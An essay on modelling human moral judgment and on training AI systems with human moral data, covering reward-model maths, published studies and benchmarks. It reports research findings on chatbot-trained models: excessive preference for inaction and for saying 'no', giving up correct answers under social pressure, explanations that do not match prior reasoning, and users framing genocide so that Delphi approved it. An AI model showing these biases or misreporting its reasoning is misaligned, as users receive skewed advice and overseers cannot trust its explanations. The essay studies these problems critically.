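Researchers have used the Moral Machine's millions of answers about driverless cars to estimate people's values instead of assuming them. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) gives each feature of a character a weight, adds up the weights of everyone an option would save, and converts the difference between the two totals into the probability that a user chooses each option. Suppose a user gives each person 1 point, adds 0.6 for a child and subtracts 0.3 for an elderly person. Saving one child is worth 1.6 points and saving two elderly people is worth 1.4, so this user would save the child about 55 percent of the time.

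Each user usually judged only 13 scenarios, too few to estimate many weights. The model therefore assumes that a person's weights vary around a group average, and uses other people's answers to help estimate them. It can also learn that people who value infants highly tend to value pregnant women highly. The researchers fitted it to eight judgments per person and predicted the remaining five. Its predictions improved as the group grew from 4 people to 128, while those of a version that treated everyone separately did not.

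The model also helped explain response times. Among 1,727 Americans, people took longer to respond when the model's predicted probability of either choice was near 50 percent. Quinlan and Cohen's value theory also predicts this pattern, which can be explained without a separate emotional process.

A model that adds up a weight for each feature can miss the effects of combinations of features. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) compared simple models with a neural network, a flexible program that can learn such combinations by itself. When the network predicts people's choices well and the simple model doesn't, the simple model is missing something that affects those choices. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), they used this method to improve their model step by step. They found, for example, that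 people hold children less responsible than adults for crossing the street illegally.

Centaur is the model most focused on prediction. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained an existing language model on 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialized psychological models did in almost every experiment, and it also did well on moral decisions outside its training data. But the original language model had learned from vast amounts of text, probably including many discussions of trolley cases, so success on familiar dilemmas is weak evidence of success on unfamiliar ones.

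### The footbridge variations as a test

Greene's experiments with variations of the footbridge case can be used to compare three of these models, though he did not design them to test any of the three. The table compares the share of people who approved with what each model implies. The figures for the intention model were calculated with the settings from the Hank experiment, on the assumptions that using the man to stop the trolley counts as intended harm and that the chance of intended harm is 10 percent when the death is a side effect.

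| | Push the man by hand | Drop him through a trapdoor | Knock a bystander off while running to the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who approved | about 3 in 10 | about 6 in 10 | about 8 in 10 |
| Moral grammar | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Intention model | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Learned action values | Low approval | Higher approval | Low approval |

Moral grammar and the intention model correctly predict that people won't object to knocking over the bystander, but they can't explain why people find the trapdoor more acceptable than a push. Learned action values explain that difference but wrongly predict that people will object to knocking over the bystander. A model that combined intentions with learned values could fit all three cases. It would also have more adjustable parameters, so it would need testing on cases not used to build it.

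Kim's model can't distinguish the three cases, because the Moral Machine's features don't include how a person dies. Centaur could give an answer, since it takes the story as text. That answer might be accurate, but it wouldn't show whether personal force, intention or something else had made the difference. In the other models, the reasons for a judgment are explicit, but a researcher must first turn the story into a diagram, a list of features or a number of fish.

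## Training AI on human moral judgments

Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz's group built Centaur to predict what people will choose, whereas companies that make chatbots use human judgments to influence what a chatbot advises and does. If most people would lie to protect a friend, an accurate model will predict that they lie, but a chatbot that recommends lying may be giving bad advice. Developers who train chatbots on human judgments therefore have to decide which ones to copy.

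### How human verdicts enter training

Language models pick up moral attitudes from human writing during pretraining, when they learn to continue enormous amounts of text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined seven models before and after the further training that turns them into chatbots. After pretraining, the models already represented care, loyalty and the other moral foundations as distinct patterns of internal activity, and the later training changed only part of this structure. Strengthening one of these patterns shifted the model's moral answers in the expected direction.

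Yu's group thinks this supports moral foundations theory over Gray's harm-based theory. But they derived each pattern from stories written to illustrate one foundation. Stories about disloyal employees and contaminated food would probably produce different patterns even if people condemned both for the same reason.

Researchers have also trained models directly on labeled cases. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples covering justice, duties, virtues, welfare and commonsense morality. They wanted cases with clear answers, so when they drew on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, they kept only posts on which at least 95 percent of voters agreed. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, learned from 1.7 million judgments and answered users' questions. It handled many everyday cases well, but users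 soon found that it would approve of genocide if they added that this would make everybody happy.

Most chatbot developers now rely on preference ratings, in which people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to score answers as the raters would, and the developers adjust the chatbot to earn high scores. Because raters choose between whole answers, their choices mix moral views with preferences about tone and length. People also tend to rate a chatbot's moral advice highly when they don't know its source, so a high rating is weak evidence that the advice is sound.

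A third method uses written principles. In 2022 Anthropic described a procedure called Constitutional AI, in which a model uses a list of principles to criticize and revise its own answers, and a model instead of a person then chooses the better of two answers. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its models to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other. It also sets a strong default toward norms that most people share, such as opposition to murder, lying and torture, and treats a serious conflict with these norms as a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. In the 2025 version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI asked models to describe the significant views fairly on contested questions, and accepted that they might stay neutral on matters some people consider wrong. Applying either document requires knowing what people broadly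 agree on, which psychologists can help to find out.

### What happens to a 60–40 split

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to tell her friend that the friend's husband is cheating. Answer A says to tell her, and answer B says to stay out of it. Of the raters who compare the two, 60 percent prefer A. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each answer a score r and assumes that

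P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

To reproduce the 60 percent, the gap between the scores must be

r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

If nearly everyone had preferred A, the gap would be much larger, so the reward model does record the disagreement. The disagreement disappears in the next stage, when the developers adjust the chatbot to earn high scores. They usually also penalize it for moving away from its original behavior. If β is the weight of that penalty, the best balance between score and penalty is

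odds of A to B = original odds × e^(0.41 / β)

Suppose the chatbot originally gave each answer half the time.

| Weight of the penalty (β) | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% |

The chatbot gives each answer as often as its raters preferred it only when β is 1. With a light penalty, it tells almost every woman who asks that she should inform her friend, although four raters in ten thought she shouldn't. Real training stops short of the exact optimum but pushes the chatbot in the same direction. The gap would also be 0.41 if every rater leaned only slightly toward A, so the reward model can't distinguish mild uncertainty from a conflict between two groups who are each certain.

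With three answers, the highest-scoring one may not be the majority's choice. Suppose answer C advises giving the husband a week to confess. The 60 percent rank the answers A, C, B, and the 40 percent rank them C, B, A. If raters see each pair equally often, A wins 60 percent of its comparisons and C wins 70 percent, because everyone prefers C to B. C therefore gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to C. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, cite work showing that preference training implicitly combines people's views in this way, which voting theorists call a Borda rule. C may well be the best compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the statistical method favors C here without anyone having decided whether to follow the majority or choose a compromise, which is an ethical question.

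Some findings fit the prediction that training exaggerates people's preferences. In 2024 Kazuhiro Takemoto reported that language models given the Moral Machine's scenarios mostly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but their decisions seemed more uncompromising. Reward training is one possible reason. Another is that researchers usually compare one model's repeated answers with the answers of thousands of different people, any one of whom might look just as uncompromising if asked the same question repeatedly.

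### Inaction, "no" and irrelevant details

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models from 2024 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. People often prefer inaction in moral dilemmas, a tendency called omission bias, but the models preferred it more strongly. One dilemma was whether to quit a job that one hates but that helps many people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it meant acting. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant leaving things as they were.

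The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 30 percent of questions like "Should I report my colleague?" A consistent model would then answer "yes" to 70 percent of questions like "Should I avoid reporting my colleague?" If it answers "yes" to only 40 percent, the 30-point gap comes from a bias toward "no", and its advice may depend on the user's wording. The gap averaged 4.6 points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

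To look for the source of these biases, the researchers compared three versions of one model, Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version trained as a chatbot had both biases, while the pretrained version and Centaur, the version trained on people's choices in experiments, had neither. Learning from human choices therefore doesn't produce these biases by itself, and chatbot training probably does. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and it doesn't show which part of chatbot training is responsible, such as preference ratings or practice in refusing harmful requests.

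Details with no moral relevance can also change a model's verdict. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabeling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to do so. They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral views could not be upheld, because the layout of the questions had influenced the answers.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested language models by putting a short unrelated story, such as a description of a picnic or a foul smell, before each moral question. In one set of questions, the right choice was clear, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama 3.2, a small model, would choose the right action by more than 30 percentage points on average, but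 neutral and pleasant stories also lowered it. Compared with a neutral story, unpleasant stories lowered the probability by little more than ten points at most in any model. The verdicts of GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, on other people's behavior did not change significantly.

Shaw's group sees a parallel with experiments in which disgust made people judge more harshly. The large replications found almost no such effect in people, so small language models seem more easily influenced this way than humans. One possible reason is that a model reads about the smell and the moral case in the same text, while a person can tell that the smell comes from the room.

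Newer models are also unstable when they act as agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. Libert and colleagues tested nine leading models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial plant and detects a chemical leak. It has been told to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that acting at once would prevent a harmful spill. The researchers rewrote each scenario five ways without changing any morally relevant fact, raised the stakes in five steps, and ran each combination 100 times. Rewording alone changed how often a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points, though this maximum can't be compared with the average effect of wording on people. No model was consistent in all three jobs, and doing well in one did not predict doing well in another.

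Social pressure can also change models' answers. In Kim and Flanigan (2026), *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, nine models answered questions from ETHICS and then saw a claim that experts or most people favored one of the answers. Misleading claims led them to give up about 37 percent of their correct answers, and helpful claims led them to correct about 37 percent of their wrong ones. On factual questions, helpful claims had more influence than misleading ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models can't tell good moral pressure from bad. However, the models initially scored only 50.3 percent on the two-option moral questions, about what guessing would produce. If their first answers were unrelated to the labels, pressure toward the labels and away from them should work about equally well. The experiment shows that the models often gave way, but it provides little evidence about whether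 they could tell which answer was right.

Models' explanations can be as unreliable as people's. In 2025, Keenan Samway and colleagues gave models more than 600 trolley problems. The models' reasoning before answering appealed more to duties, while their explanations afterwards appealed more to consequences. This resembles how people find reasons for a verdict they have already reached, although the reasoning a model writes before answering may not have produced its answer either.

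### How models' values differ from people's

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compares the moral judgments of 21 models with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans surveyed about ten years earlier. Both groups rated how wrong 116 briefly described violations were, such as copying a classmate's exam answers or joking with competitors about one's own company. The models ranked the types of violation roughly as people did, but they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as worse than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less bad. The gap was largest for loyalty, and within each company's models it tended to be larger in the more capable ones.

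Kirgis calls the results preliminary, and his design can't show whether the differences come from pretraining or later training. He suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. For example, an employee who jokes about his company's bad year is disloyal but may be telling the truth.

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) used questions adapted from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale and found that the answers of 15 AI models differed from both the public's answers and the positions of moral theories. Most of the models strongly favored impartial concern for others and rejected harming one person to help several. Philosophers who favor impartiality usually accept such harm too, so the models' answers aren't utilitarian.

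### Listing considerations and weighing them

A model can give the same verdicts as people without understanding what makes them right. Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in particular situations (*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, 2026). Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that existing tests measure moral performance but don't establish moral competence.

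The paper identifies three difficulties. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which the paper calls the facsimile problem. Moral decisions depend on many considerations that vary with context. And people around the world hold different moral views, so a model used everywhere needs to be held to a different standard from a person. One proposed test involves a man who donates sperm so that his son can have a child. A model that recognizes only the surface of the story may wrongly object that this is incest. UAB, where one of the researchers works, uses organ transplant allocation to show why this matters. A hospital would want to know that a model will judge an unusual patient's case for the right reasons.

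In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to measure AI models' reasoning as well as their verdicts. Philosophers wrote a checklist of what a good analysis should include for each of 1,000 moral dilemmas, and another model graded each answer against it. Leading models satisfied only about 60 to 75 percent of the criteria.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reply that the comparison between models and philosophers was unfair because the philosophers wrote checklists while the models wrote essays, and nobody includes every relevant consideration in an essay. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write checklists too, and measured how much of the content of the philosophers' checklists appeared in the models' checklists in 100 cases.

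| Model | Philosophers' content captured by its checklist | Score of its essays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The last four models are small, yet two of them captured more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar infer from this that even small models have extensive moral knowledge. That seems right, but the result also means that the checklist task hardly distinguishes strong models from weak ones. The essays do distinguish them, perhaps because writing an essay requires selecting and weighing considerations as well as listing them.

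Zhu and Lazar also found more than twice as many considerations that appeared only in the models' checklists as ones that appeared only in the philosophers'. GPT-5.4 judged part of this count and its own checklists came out best, so it may have favored its own way of thinking. Their criticism of the philosophers' checklists is more convincing. By MoReBench's own standard, 44 percent of them were too specific, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

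So the models have more moral knowledge than MoReBench suggested, but Zhu and Lazar's result doesn't resolve the problems raised by Haas's group or the studies of wording. A model could list every relevant fact about the chemical leak and still act differently when someone rephrases the report. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) also point out that most tests use short cases in which the author has already picked out the morally relevant facts. In their experiments, models generally did better than untrained people on such cases, but several did worse when they had to find the relevant facts among irrelevant ones.

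### Four ways to use human judgments

Suppose a company has to decide what a driverless car should do when it can save either a child or an elderly person.

The simplest method is to copy the average verdict. Moral Machine users spared the young about three times in four, so a self-driving car that copied them would save the child. But when Bigman and Gray let people choose equal treatment, about 80 percent did, so the average verdict depends on how the question is asked. Copying works better for acts that people almost everywhere judge alike, such as betraying one's group or stealing. It also reproduces people's biases, such as the Moral Machine users' preference for high-status characters.

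A company could instead train only on considered judgments, those people still hold after the question is reworded, the order is changed and they have had time to think. Psychologists know how to run these tests, and unstable judgments make poor training data. But a stable judgment can still be wrong, and different methods of reflection can lead to different answers. When equal treatment was an option, most people ignored age, while the veil-of-ignorance exercise moved people toward saving the younger patient. Psychologists can describe both effects, but which method produces better judgments is an ethical question, because it depends on whether ignorance of one's own position makes a choice fairer.

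The third possibility is to teach a model the procedure people use, so that it can judge cases nobody has rated. The model might work out what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same, or what everyone affected would agree to. This comes closest to what Haas's group means by competence. In practice, nobody knows the whole procedure, and each of the models tested on the footbridge variations failed at least one of them. Moral judgment also differs from language, where nobody could object that the rules English speakers follow are bad English. If psychologists discovered the rules behind moral judgment, people could still ask whether to follow them. For instance, many people reject the influence of luck on blame once they see both outcomes side by side.

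The fourth is to represent disagreement instead of removing it. Libert and colleagues cite three versions of this idea. A model can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt whichever outlook its user or operator specifies, or give each answer as often as people do. The first suits the woman whose friend's husband is cheating, because she could read the case for telling and the case for waiting. The third would give her one of them at random. A car has to act, so it can't just present a range. Letting each buyer choose the car's outlook would bring back the problem that people prefer cars that protect their passengers at other people's expense.

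Representing disagreement can also conflict with consistency. Libert's group requires a competent agent to be decisive and considers a model unreliable if it acts only half the time in identical situations. By that standard, a model whose actions accurately reproduced a 60–40 split among its raters would do badly. An agent could avoid the conflict by consistently referring contested decisions to a person, which Libert's group counts as decisive.

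In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) argue that because reasonable people disagree, developers should assess whether a model's reasoning is reasonable and consistent instead of scoring its answers against a single correct one. Someone must then decide which disagreements are reasonable. Surveys show how many people hold a view, and repeat surveys show how many give the same answer again, but neither shows whether the view is reasonable. In a society where 95 percent of people approved of slavery, that approval would have passed the filter that Hendrycks's group applied to the Reddit stories.
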